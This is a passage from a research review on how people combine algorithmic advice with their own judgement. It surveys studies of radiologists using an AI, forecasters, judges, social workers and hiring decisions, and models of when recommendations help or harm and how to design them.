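Agarwal and colleagues ran the most detailed test of these ideas, first reported in a 2023 version of the same paper. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each medical condition and had no access to the history.

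The radiologists reported a probability for each condition and whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covered two broad findings: airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Few lung conditions have a definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai. They counted a condition as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%.

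Most participants (159) saw each patient only once. Another 33, at a hospital group in Vietnam, judged the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 judged 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It had an AUC of 0.85, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided report had an AUC of 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

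The radiologists didn't get that gain. When they saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history reduced their error by 4.0%, which shows that they had useful information the AI lacked. AI predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. They did harm when the AI was uncertain, or when the radiologist, working alone, would have been confident that a condition was absent.

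Under-response alone can't produce that harm. To find out what could, the researchers fitted several versions of Grether's formula to the judgements of the 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without AI. The best-fitting version, by a wide margin, was one in which radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, with w_R = 0.26 and w_H = 0.88. With a weight of 0.26, evidence of 4 to 1 from the AI counts as only about 1.4 to 1. The radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight and also overlooked that its prediction was based on the same X-ray they had read.

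The researchers then sorted the cases by comparing the correct likelihood ratio with the one that ignores shared evidence. The average error, measured as the gap between the reported probability and the panel's verdict, was 0.22.

| Update that ignores shared evidence, compared with the correct one | Share of cases | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, no larger | 25.1% | −0.095 |
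| Same direction, larger | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The average effect is close to zero because the three changes almost cancel when weighted by each group's share. If under-response were the only mistake, error should have fallen in all three groups. The fitted model predicts the right direction for each group but much smaller effects, for example −0.018 in the first group, so it is better at predicting where AI help will do harm than how much harm it will do.

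The researchers did not pre-register the procedure for choosing between the models. They also leave open why radiologists behave this way. The radiologists might be bad at updating, or they might update correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. The second problem would probably be easier to fix.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) used AI recommendations in words instead of precise probabilities and also found that people gave them too little weight. Overconfidence partly explained under-response in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky.

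Agarwal and colleagues also worked out whether the AI, the radiologist, or the radiologist with the AI's help should decide each case, given the AI's prediction. They did this for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, assuming that a radiologist's time costs $10 per case. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs a great deal more, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. There would be no reason to hide the prediction from an ideal Bayesian radiologist. Even with such a radiologist, if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI alone would decide 21% of cases because the radiologist would make the same decision anyway.

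This is an argument for selective automation, in which the algorithm decides some cases and leaves the rest to the person. Compared with unaided radiologists, the most accurate division of cases reduced the harm from wrong decisions and saved about $4.90 of a radiologist's time per case. The calculation covers one condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment, but radiologists who know that the AI sends them only the hard cases might judge them differently. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, without the two mistakes, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help.

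### Giving advice a constant weight

People who forecast quantities may follow a simpler rule of averaging their own figure with the algorithm's, using the same weight every time. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naïve advice weighting.

Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products. A manager who is a little too pessimistic would forecast 90 for each, but knows that a promotion will add 30 to sales of the first, and so forecasts 120 and 90. Actual sales turn out to be 130 and 100. If the manager gives the algorithm's forecasts and their own equal weight, the averages are 110 and 95. These are too close to the algorithm's forecast for the first product, where the manager knew about the promotion, and too far from it for the second, where the manager had no extra information. No constant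 weight gets both products right, but the manager could do so by starting from the algorithm's forecasts and adding 30 to the first for the promotion.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong showed people online an algorithm's predictions and asked them to forecast demand for 20 products. They confirmed that people tend to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, and found that this increased forecasting error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, they showed people which inputs the algorithm used, without explaining how it used them, and error fell by 25%. In a third, they steered people away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's forecast only for what they privately knew, which reduced error by 34%.

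People who average their own estimate with a prediction make different mistakes from people who double-count shared evidence. In the shared-test example, averaging 80% with 80% gives the correct answer, 80%, while double-counting gives 94%. When two independent sources agree, people should become more confident, but averagers don't. A designer can tell the two groups apart by showing people a prediction that matches their own estimate and checking whether their estimate changes.

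Telling people which inputs an algorithm uses may not be enough to stop them from double-counting. The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray, but they still behaved as if its prediction were independent evidence. Their task was harder than the manager's, because they had to judge how much of the AI's prediction was based on things they had already seen in the image. A manager who sees that promotions aren't among the inputs knows what to add.

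## Modelling effort, defaults and differing aims

Advice from a program can do harm even when a person combines evidence perfectly. The person may skip examining the case, have different aims from those built into the program, or fear blame for overruling it. Teaching people to update correctly would not solve these problems, so designers have to model them separately from errors in updating.

### Paying for information

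Economists often model effort with rational inattention, a theory in which people buy information at a cost. A doctor can examine a patient as thoroughly as they like, but a more informative examination takes more time and concentration, and the doctor weighs this cost against the benefit of a better decision. The usual measure of cost is based on entropy, which for a probability p of disease is

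−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Entropy is highest at a probability of 50% and falls to zero at certainty. The effort of an examination is modelled as κ times the average reduction in entropy it produces, and κ is higher for a doctor who is tired or rushed.

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, apply this theory to decisions with two possible states, such as ill and healthy. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The doctor's best strategy is to keep examining until the probability of disease reaches an upper or a lower limit:

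e^(1/κ) / (e^(1/κ) + 1) or 1 / (e^(1/κ) + 1).

If κ is about 0.91, these limits are 75% and 25%. A doctor who starts between them always finishes at one or the other, and so is right 75% of the time. A doctor who starts outside them doesn't examine the patient.

Suppose 30% of patients are ill. A program that takes no effort to read rules out the disease in half of all patients and leaves the other half at 60%. The doctor now examines only the second half. The formulas of Boyacı and colleagues give these results:

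| Per 100 patients | Doctor alone | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 75 | 87.5 |
| Ill patients left untreated | 22.5 | 3.75 |
| Healthy patients treated | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| Effort (doctor alone = 100) | 100 | 114 |

Accuracy rises, and Boyacı and colleagues prove that it cannot fall in this setting. But the doctor treats more than three times as many healthy patients. Most examinations that start from 30% end at the lower limit, where the doctor doesn't treat. Most that start from 60% end at the upper limit, where the doctor treats and is wrong a quarter of the time. A hospital that considers needless treatment more than three times as bad as a missed case would be worse off with this program.

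Total effort rises because the remaining patients are harder to judge. According to Boyacı and colleagues, this happens when people are most constrained, for example by time pressure or multitasking. A more rushed doctor with limits of 67% and 33% would examine nobody without the program, because 30% is already below the lower limit. With the program, this doctor would examine half the patients. A manager who introduces a program to relieve overworked staff may therefore give them more work.

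### When advice stops a useful test

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, ask whether accuracy is still safe in more complicated decisions. They measure decision quality by the expected outcome E[Y(D)], without subtracting the person's effort. Let G(b) be the decision quality of someone who starts with belief b, collects whatever information is worth its cost to them, and then decides. Advice replaces the starting belief with one of several new beliefs, which average out to the old one. Its effect on decision quality is therefore

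average of G over the new beliefs − G(starting belief).

If G is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, no advice can lower decision quality. If it isn't, a program with only two messages lowers decision quality at some starting belief.

With two states, G is always convex. A belief is then a number from 0 to 1, and the value of deciding at once is convex in that belief because it is the highest of several straight lines, one for each action. Someone who collects information ends at one of two limits, which are the same for every starting belief between them. Between these limits, G is a straight line joining the values at each end, and replacing part of a convex curve with such a line leaves it convex. This extends the finding of Boyacı and colleagues to any number of actions, any payoffs, and any cost that equals the average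 fall in some measure of uncertainty.

The guarantee can fail with only three states. In an example from Chen and colleagues, patients have a mild condition, a severe condition, or one that makes treatment harmful. Not treating is worth 0 for everyone. The cost of information is the reduction in entropy, with κ = 1.

| Patient | Share | Payoff if treated | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
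| Mild | 30% | 1 | 44.5% | 0% |
| Treatment harmful | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe | 10% | 3 | 85.6% | 100% |

Without the AI, the doctor runs tests that separate most of the patients who would benefit from treatment from those it would harm. Treating mild patients adds 0.133 to the average payoff and treating severe ones adds 0.257, while harmful treatment subtracts 0.026, for a total of 0.364. The AI then identifies every severe case. Of the remaining patients, one third are mild and two thirds would be harmed by treatment. Testing them could only yield the small benefit of treating the mild ones, and that is no longer worth the effort, so the doctor stops testing and treats none of them. The average payoff drops to 0.300, a loss of 17.6%, even though the AI made no mistakes and the doctor interpreted it correctly.

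The doctor is better off, but patients bear the loss. The effort of testing falls from 0.244 per patient to zero, so the doctor's payoff after subtracting effort rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

An AI that identified all three types would reverse the loss and bring the payoff to 0.6, so quality can fall and then rise as a program becomes more informative. Chen and colleagues also show that making advice easier to interpret can lower quality, because advice can't discourage people from testing if they ignore it.

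The size of the harm varies widely. In their other main example, advice shifts attention away from three important categories of case to a routine one, and quality falls by only 0.6%. These are calculations from a model, so they don't show how often advice stops useful tests in practice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky did measure a loss of effort in their fact-checking experiment. A hospital could look for the same problem by recording which follow-up tests doctors order before and after it introduces a program.

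The guarantee for two states also depends on being able to acquire any amount of information. Suppose instead that the only available examination makes the doctor right 95% of the time, and that the doctor considers it worth doing only if it raises accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. With a program that is right 84% of the time, the doctor examines the patient and 95% of decisions are correct. If the program's accuracy improves to 90%, the doctor follows it without doing the examination, and the share of correct decisions falls to 90%.

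Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make the general argument that an organisation that needs people's effort may prefer a less reliable AI. Whether it should prefer one depends on how it values that effort. If the burden of the examination really is equivalent to losing 10 points of accuracy, the weaker program is worth 85 after subtracting that burden, and the stronger one is worth 90. Making a program worse is also a crude remedy if the hospital could simply ask for the examination first.

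### Recommendations as defaults

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, study people who treat a recommendation as a default and find it costly to deviate. Consider a judge who decides whether to detain a defendant before trial (D = 1) or release them (D = 0). Detaining someone who would have caused no trouble costs c_1. Releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses their court date costs c_0. If p is the probability of such trouble, detaining has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_1 and releasing has an expected cost of p·c_0. The judge should detain when

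p > c_1 / (c_1 + c_0).

Now suppose the program recommends detention. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and turns out to be wrong, the judge expects to pay an additional personal cost, Δ. The threshold becomes

c_1 / (c_1 + c_0 + Δ).

With c_1 = c_0 = 1 and Δ = 2, the risk threshold for detention falls from 50% to 25%. A judge who puts the risk at 40% after taking the recommendation into account thinks release is the better choice, but still detains the defendant. This leads to over-adherence, because the judge's private information U changes the decision only when it is strong enough to overcome the fear of going against the advice and being wrong.

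Δ has two explanations. One is institutional, because a bad outcome after an override can lead to an audit, a lawsuit or public anger. The other is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. People who compare their result with what the recommendation would have achieved feel a mistaken override as a loss. Wrongly detaining someone against a recommendation to release may also carry an extra penalty, but it is probably smaller, since nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Albright (2023), a study of bail decisions that found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks.

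In one of their examples, the program sees a number X and the judge sees a number U. Each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and there will be trouble if they add up to 1 or more. The program recommends detention when X is above some cutoff and release otherwise. With c_1 = c_0 = 1, an unaided judge is wrong in 25% of cases. The results with the program are:

| Extra cost Δ | Errors with cutoff at 0.50 | Best cutoff | Errors with best cutoff |
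|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.50 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 0.56 | 13.9% |
| 8 | 16.5% | 0.62 | 15.5% |

As Δ grows, the program should recommend detention less often, because judges follow that recommendation too readily. McLaughlin and Spiess prove this more generally for small Δ, under some conditions on how the two sides' information is distributed. The table also shows that a better cutoff recovers only a small part of the loss.

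Letting the program also give no recommendation helps more, assuming judges then face no penalty for either decision. With Δ = 8, the best design recommends release when X is below about 0.38, recommends detention when X is above about 0.77, and makes no recommendation in between. Errors fall from 15.5% to 9.6%. With Δ = 0, this third message also helps because it conveys more information, but errors fall only from 12.5% to 8.3%. The gain is larger with Δ = 8 because judges can use what they know in cases where the program's prediction is uncertain.

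Withholding a risk score can help even though it removes information. A judge who sees a score may read anything above 50% as a recommendation to detain. A score of 51% then has the full effect of such a recommendation, although it hardly differs from 49%. Hiding scores close to the threshold loses very little information and removes this distortion, but only if judges don't treat a missing score as a warning.

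McLaughlin and Spiess show that some recommendations do more harm than giving none, but that a program that can withhold recommendations can be designed to do at least as well as both the judge alone and the algorithm alone. A program that never makes a recommendation matches the judge alone. To do at least as well as the algorithm, the program can recommend whatever it would do itself (the automation benchmark). In this model, judges who are reluctant to override a recommendation do so only when they have strong evidence, so their overrides improve on the algorithm's decisions on average. These results don't guarantee complementarity, in which the judge and the algorithm together do better than either alone.

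### When the person wants something else

The judge in that model shares the designer's aims apart from the fear of blame. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies people whose aims differ from the start. One of Xu's examples is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program scores reports of maltreatment. Reports that score above certain thresholds go forward automatically, and a social worker decides the rest.

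Suppose 60% of reports deserve an investigation. The agency wants to investigate whenever the probability that a report deserves it is above 50%, but investigations are a burden for the social worker, who wants to investigate only when it is at least 80%. Xu calls the range between 50% and 80% the disagreement interval. The worker also looks at each report, and this private evidence is correct 80% of the time, so it shifts the odds by a factor of 4. Without a program, suspicious evidence raises the worker's belief from 60% to 86% and reassuring evidence lowers it to 27%. The worker therefore follows the evidence and is right on 80 reports out of 100.

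The most informative program available puts 40 of the 100 reports at 90% and the other 60 at 40%. The agency investigates the first group itself. In the second group, even suspicious evidence raises the worker's estimate only to 73%, so the worker never investigates, whatever the private evidence shows. The agency could instead use a less informative program that moves 15 of the high-risk reports into the low-risk group. That group now has 75 reports at 50%, and suspicious evidence raises the worker's estimate to exactly 80%, the minimum at which the worker will investigate.

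| Arrangement | Correct decisions per 100 reports |
|---|---|
| Worker alone | 80 |
| Most informative program, agency handles the 90% group | 72 |
| Most informative program, worker decides everything | 68 |
| Less informative program, agency handles the 90% group | 82.5 |

Xu proves that when the most informative program isn't best, the designer should usually keep one message as strong as possible and weaken the other, as in this example. Full information can be best again when the program is confident, because people with different thresholds tend to agree when a probability is close to 0% or 100%. The third row shows how requiring a person to make every decision can backfire. Xu finds that handing a case to the person is worthwhile only if their evidence could lead them to either action and the designer would agree with them either way.

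To make this calculation, the agency must know the worker's threshold and the quality of the worker's private evidence. If the threshold were really 81%, the worker would never investigate a report at 50%, and the less informative program would get only 60 reports right.

Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, ask how far a program could control decisions just by choosing what to recommend. They start with a person who has no private information and responds to each recommendation in a fixed way. The program can produce a given decision if, and only if, some recommendation would lead the person to make it. In one example, a loan manager under-responds to probabilities by taking the square root of the odds. An applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, or 4 to 1, but the manager treats this as 2 to 1, or 67%. If the program reports 94% instead, or about 16 to 1, the manager arrives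 at 80%. A program can learn how the manager responds from past cases in which it reported its true estimates, as long as it gave different recommendations for applicants who looked the same to the manager.

This control fails when the manager wants different decisions from those the program is designed to produce and knows how it distorts its reports, because the manager can then work back to the true figure and act on that. Xu and Dean show that when the program's reporting rule and the manager's response each take the other into account, the reports can credibly convey only a range that contains the true figure.

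To see why, suppose the true value m is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The program wants the decision to equal m, while the manager wants m + b. With two messages, "below a" and "above a", the manager chooses the middle of the range plus b, which gives a/2 + b or (1 + a)/2 + b. If m is exactly a, the program must be indifferent between the two messages, which requires

a = 1/2 + 2b.

The further apart the two sides' aims are, the less a recommendation can convey. When b is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.7, and a more precise recommendation from the program wouldn't be credible. When b is 0.25 or more, no cutoff below 1 satisfies the equation, so the manager learns nothing.

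### Who is entitled to set the objective

All these models need a standard for judging decisions, which the researchers assume. McLaughlin and Spiess count the costs of wrong detentions and releases but leave out the judge's fear of blame. Xu evaluates results by the designer's payoffs. Chen and colleagues leave out the doctor's effort because, they argue, organisations often evaluate decisions separately and can't easily observe effort. The models can help a designer pursue an objective, but they can't establish that the designer has a right to impose it.

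Who may set the objective depends on whose decision it is. A patient who wants treatment only above 80%, when the hospital would treat above 50%, may weigh the side effects differently. The patient lives with the result, so the objective should use the patient's threshold, and steering them towards 50% would override their choice. A loan manager or social worker acts on behalf of others, so the bank or agency can set the objective within the law. A judge's discretion comes from the law, and supplying the software doesn't give a company authority over it.

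Effort also deserves some weight, because a doctor can spend a saved hour on another patient. In the three-state example, advice lowers decision quality by 0.064 but saves effort worth 0.244 to the doctor. This is an improvement if the hospital values the saved effort at more than about 26% of its value to the doctor. The hospital should make this judgement explicitly instead of leaving it to whoever trains the model.

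Some differences in aims are better fixed by addressing their cause. For example, if judges follow recommendations because they fear an audit, changing how the court reviews overrides may do more good than adjusting the cutoff.

The method of influence matters as well. In Xu's example, the less informative program leaves out detail, but its probabilities are calibrated and it still works when the social worker knows exactly how it was designed. The loan program reports 94% when the true figure is 80%, and it works only if the manager doesn't know this. Xu and Dean warn that a tool like this could lead to "accountability laundering", in which the designer gets the decisions it wants while the person who appears to make them takes the blame.

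## Designing recommendations and deciding when to give none

A judge who fears blame for overriding a program can decide better if the program sometimes gives no recommendation. People depart from recommendations because they know something the program doesn't, want something different, or make careless mistakes, and a designer often can't tell which. In a November 2026 revision of their paper, McLaughlin and Spiess describe how decisions respond to recommendations without assuming why people depart from them. Their framework borrows from the analysis of medical trials in which some patients don't take their assigned treatment.

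### How a recommendation changes a decision

The program looks at the data X and sends one of three messages: "treat" (R = 1), "don't treat" (R = 0) or no recommendation (R = ∅). For a given patient, let D(1), D(0) and D(∅) be the decisions the doctor would make after each message. Only one of these decisions ever happens, but together they describe how the doctor responds. Each can be 0 or 1, so there are eight possible patterns, which fall into four types:

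| Response type | D(0) | D(∅) | D(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comply | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Comply | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Defy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Change | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the "change" rows, any recommendation reverses the decision the doctor would have made without one. The types describe individual cases, so the same doctor can comply for one patient and ignore the program for the next.

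The framework needs an assumption called exclusion, which is that a recommendation affects the patient only by changing the decision. This fails if, for example, a doctor who treats against the program's advice also lowers the dose. It also needs monotonicity, which is that a recommendation never pushes the doctor in the opposite direction:

D(0) ≤ D(∅) ≤ D(1).

Monotonicity rules out defying and changing. This assumption is reasonable for most sensible programs, but a doctor who thinks a program is badly biased might do the opposite of what it recommends.

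Two facts about each case are then enough to predict the decision. The active decision, A = D(∅), is what the doctor does when the program is in use but gives no recommendation. Compliance, C, is 1 if the doctor would adopt a recommendation whichever way it pointed, and 0 otherwise. The decision is

D = R if the program gives a recommendation and C = 1, and D = A otherwise.

The active decision can differ from D_alone, the decision the doctor would make if the hospital had no program. A doctor who knows that the program gives no recommendation in difficult cases may examine those patients more carefully. A and C can also depend on the whole rule f, because people interpret a message based on when the program sends it. For example, a recommendation to treat gives the doctor little information about a patient if the program recommends treatment for everyone.

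### Whose decisions change

McLaughlin and Spiess split the expected outcome E[Y(D)] into two parts. The triage effect is the result if someone carried out every recommendation directly and the doctor decided the remaining cases as if there were no program. The response effect is everything that happens because real people behave differently:

- Where the program gives a recommendation, the response effect adds Y(D) − Y(R). This is positive when the doctor overrides a bad recommendation and negative when the doctor overrides a good one.
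- Where it gives none, the response effect adds Y(D) − Y(D_alone), which is positive if the program's silence leads to a better decision.

A designer with good records can estimate the triage effect before anyone uses the program, but the response effect depends on how people react to a rule they may never have seen.

The benefit of each recommendation can also be worked out from A and C. Suppose the doctor makes the active decision everywhere, and then the program starts sending messages. "Treat" changes the decision only for patients whom the doctor would otherwise leave untreated (A = 0) and for whom the doctor complies (C = 1). Each of these patients gains Y(1) − Y(0), the effect of treatment. "Don't treat" changes the decision only where A = 1 and C = 1, and each of those patients loses that effect. In total,

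E[Y(D)] = E[Y(A)] + (effect of treatment on those whom "treat" moves into treatment) − (effect on those whom "don't treat" moves out of it),

where each bracket is a sum over the patients concerned, divided by the number of all patients. The effect on everyone else drops out. The automation benchmark, by contrast, depends on τ(x), the average effect over all patients with the same data.

The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and the doctor can see signs in the examination room that divide them into three groups:

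| Patients | Active decision | Does the doctor comply? | Effect of treatment on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Treat | No | +10 |
| 25 | Don't treat | Yes | −8 |
| 15 | Treat | Yes | −4 |

The average effect is +3.4, so the automation benchmark is to treat. But the doctor already treats the 60 patients who benefit, and a recommendation to treat would only lead the doctor to treat 25 more patients, all of whom treatment harms. Compared with treating nobody, the total effect is 340 if the program recommends treatment, 540 if it gives no recommendation and 600 if it recommends against treatment. The best recommendation is therefore against treatment, the opposite of the automation benchmark.

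This result depends on the doctor continuing to ignore the program for the first group. If the doctor followed "don't treat" for more than 6 of those 60 patients, giving no recommendation would be better. The hospital would also have to explain that the recommendation is meant for doubtful cases. A doctor who thought it applied to all 100 patients would be misled, and might stop following it after seeing how many of them clearly needed treatment.

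Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, gives a more extreme example. Each of two treatments is best for half of all patients, and only the clinician can see which one a patient needs. A program can send the clinician one of two messages. The first leads the clinician to use their own judgement, and the second leads to a standard treatment. Always sending the first message gives every patient the right treatment, while a program that imposed treatments could be right only half the time. Della Penna concludes that researchers should first decide on their goal. The value of the recommendations matters if clinicians will keep making the decision, but a hospital that eventually wants to assign treatments directly needs to know the effects of the treatments themselves.

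The usual design is still right in some cases. If people follow every recommendation and the program must always give one, the automation benchmark is best. If people follow every recommendation but the program can stay silent, and silence doesn't change how they decide, the best rule maximises the triage effect alone. It gives a recommendation only where the recommended action does better on average than the unaided person.

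### The hiring experiment

McLaughlin and Spiess tested these ideas in a pre-registered online experiment in which each participant made 25 hiring decisions. Applicants were either good or bad, and this depended on their role and their personality type. The participant saw only the role, and the algorithm saw only the personality type. Each of the five types had two engineering applicants, two sales applicants and one communications applicant:

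| Personality type | Engineering (2) | Sales (2) | Communications (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Bad | Bad |
| B | Good | Good | Bad |
| C | Good | Good | Bad |
| D | Good | Good | Good |
| E | Good | Bad | Good |

Participants could look at a chart of this pool throughout. Someone who used the role perfectly, by hiring everyone except the communications applicants, would be right 76% of the time. An algorithm using only the personality type could also reach 76%.

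The researchers recruited people through the website Prolific and paid them $2.04, plus $2 if a randomly chosen decision turned out to be correct. About 35% of the 1,675 people who started failed an initial comprehension question, and 1,083 completed the study. Roughly 120 of them had no algorithm and about 240 used each of four rules. Participants also saw an explanation of their rule, but never learned whether their decisions were right. Each rule would be best under a different assumption about behaviour:

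- Predictive: people follow every recommendation and would choose at random without one. This is the automation benchmark.
- Complementary: people hire engineers whatever the algorithm recommends, follow it for everyone else, and would choose at random without a recommendation.
- Triage: people follow every recommendation and use the role well when there is none.
- Complementary triage: people hire engineers regardless, follow recommendations for everyone else, and use the role well when there is none.

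The next table shows what each rule recommended and the share of correct decisions. "Carried out directly" is the triage effect, calculated with the control group's decisions where the rule gave no recommendation. "Perfect use" is the score of someone who drew every possible conclusion from the role, the message and the chart. Both can be calculated from the pool and the control group's decisions.

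| Rule | A | B and C | D | E | Carried out directly | Participants | Perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | None | None | None | – | 69.5% | 76% |
| Predictive | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76% | 76.2% | 84% |
| Complementary | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire | 72% | 81.6% | 92% |
| Triage | Don't hire | None | Hire | Hire | 75% | 78.8% | 92% |
| Complementary triage | Don't hire | None | Hire | Don't hire | 71% | 80.1% | 96% |

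The complementary rule would make worse decisions than the predictive rule if its recommendations were followed automatically, yet people who used it did 5.4 percentage points better. The difference comes from type E applicants, three of whom are good and two bad, so the predictive rule recommends hiring all five. But two of the good applicants are engineers, whom participants hire anyway. Two of the other three are bad, so "don't hire" is more useful advice. The same reversal occurs in the example of the 100 patients.

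Participants using any of the three rules other than the predictive one did significantly better than both the control group and the best possible algorithm alone, so all three rules achieved complementarity. Participants using the predictive rule only matched what the algorithm could have done alone.

### Why the best rule in theory did not win

Complementary triage should have allowed people to get 96% of decisions right. They got 80.1% right, slightly below the 81.6% for the complementary rule. The difference is too small to show that either rule is better, but complementary triage clearly didn't deliver its theoretical advantage.

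The only difference between the two rules is that complementary triage gives no recommendation for types B and C. A participant who sees no recommendation can therefore infer that the applicant is one of those types, so anyone in sales is good and anyone in communications is bad. A participant who works this out from the chart gets all ten of these applicants right. The complementary rule recommends hiring all ten, which is right for eight.

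In practice, people's own decisions were noisy. Without recommendations, participants hired applicants in each role roughly as often as applicants in that role were good. About 60% of sales applicants are good, so always hiring them would be right 60% of the time, but hiring a random 60% of them would be right only 52% of the time. On types B and C, the control group was right in about 77% of cases, below the 80% they would have reached by following a simple recommendation to hire. Giving no recommendation is therefore better only if it makes people decide more carefully or they can work out what the missing recommendation means.

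Understanding the rule also seemed to matter. Of the 961 participants who had an algorithm, 585 correctly answered every question about how it worked, and the three better rules outperformed the predictive one only in this group. But participants answered these questions after being assigned a rule, and each group was asked about its own rule. The people who gave perfect answers about a harder rule may have been more capable, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result.

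Because the task was artificial, the researchers knew whether every applicant was good, including those whom participants rejected, and exactly what each side could see. They could therefore show that the most accurate algorithm isn't always the best adviser, and trace the difference to particular applicants. But the task can't show how often this happens in real hiring. Participants knew that every engineer was good, which made it easy to tell when to override the algorithm. A real manager has only a vague idea of how much an interview reveals, and the algorithm's designer knows even less about what the manager has learned.

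### Learning from people's mistakes

A company that wants to design recommendations usually has records of past decisions made without an algorithm. These records contain no information about compliance, since there were no recommendations to follow. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore make assumptions about compliance and choose the maximin rule, which gives the best result in the worst case that the assumptions and data allow.

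They start from the mistakes people make when they decide alone, meaning cases where the opposite decision would have been better. Suppose that of every 100 applicants of some type whom managers hire, 36 are bad. If the algorithm recommends against hiring this type, and managers are equally likely to comply whether or not they were about to make a mistake, the recommendation prevents 36 bad hires for every 64 good ones it blocks. If losing a good hire matters as much as preventing a bad one, this makes things worse. But if managers are five times as likely to comply when they were about to make a mistake, perhaps because they already had doubts, the recommendation prevents 180 bad hires for every 64 good ones it blocks.

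Let κ be the smallest ratio the designer is willing to assume between compliance on mistakes and compliance on correct decisions. When both kinds of mistake are equally costly, a recommendation to reverse people's decisions is safe if the share of mistakes among those decisions is at least

1 / (1 + κ).

If recommendations in both directions pass this test, the rule gives the one with the larger guaranteed gain. If neither passes, it gives no recommendation. When κ = 1, the threshold is one half and this is the rule that maximises the triage effect.

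Apart from monotonicity, the guarantee requires that people sometimes comply when they would otherwise make a mistake. It also requires that when people ignore the algorithm or receive no recommendation, they decide at least as well on average as they would have alone. This would fail if people became lazy and stopped preparing for the cases left to them.

The researchers applied this method to the control group's decisions, as if they knew nothing about the roles. The recommendations change with κ:

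| Assumed κ | A | B and C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | None | None | Hire | None |
| 1 | None | Hire | Hire | Hire |
| 2 | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire |
| 5 | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire |

The method produces the predictive rule when κ = 2 and the complementary rule when κ = 5. In the experiment, these rules scored 76.2% and 81.6% respectively, but a designer could not have determined the right value of κ from the control group's data. The method is useful for turning a belief about compliance into a rule and for showing how much the rule depends on that belief.

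The method also assumes that the designer knows what would have happened under both decisions, but an employer rarely learns how good a rejected applicant would have been. The missing outcomes aren't a random sample, because managers reject applicants partly for reasons that aren't in the records. Estimating those outcomes from hired applicants with similar records would make the rejected applicants look too good if managers had noticed real problems.

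Existing programs also often give the same recommendation to everyone with the same data, so there is no record of what a different recommendation would have led to. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, 2021) develops a cautious method for this situation and applies it to a program that assesses defendants before trial. The method limits the probability that a new rule leads to worse outcomes than the old one.

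### Trying recommendations at random

A designer can avoid guessing about compliance by assigning different rules at random and comparing the outcomes. For each kind of case x, the designer picks the message with the best average outcome among everyone who received it, whether or not they followed it. The designer doesn't need to know who complied or what would have happened under the other decision.

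This strategy requires invariance, which means that people's active decisions and compliance are the same whichever rule is in use. Otherwise, a message that worked well under one rule may work badly under another.

The hiring experiment suggests that invariance can fail. McLaughlin and Spiess used its results to choose the best message for each personality type, and this produced exactly the triage rule. If invariance held, a rule built this way should do at least as well as every rule in the experiment, apart from chance. But participants who used the triage rule scored 78.8%, 2.8 percentage points below those who used the complementary rule. Given the standard errors, it would be unusual for chance alone to produce a gap this large.

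It could well fail here because what a participant can infer from a recommendation, or from its absence, depends on the rule. "Hire" means that the applicant is of type B, C, D or E under the predictive rule, but only D or E under the triage rule, so a participant who understands the difference will respond differently to the same word. Similarly, the absence of a recommendation carries no information in the control group, but under the triage rule it means that the applicant is of type B or C. A designer should therefore test the complete rule again after choosing its parts.

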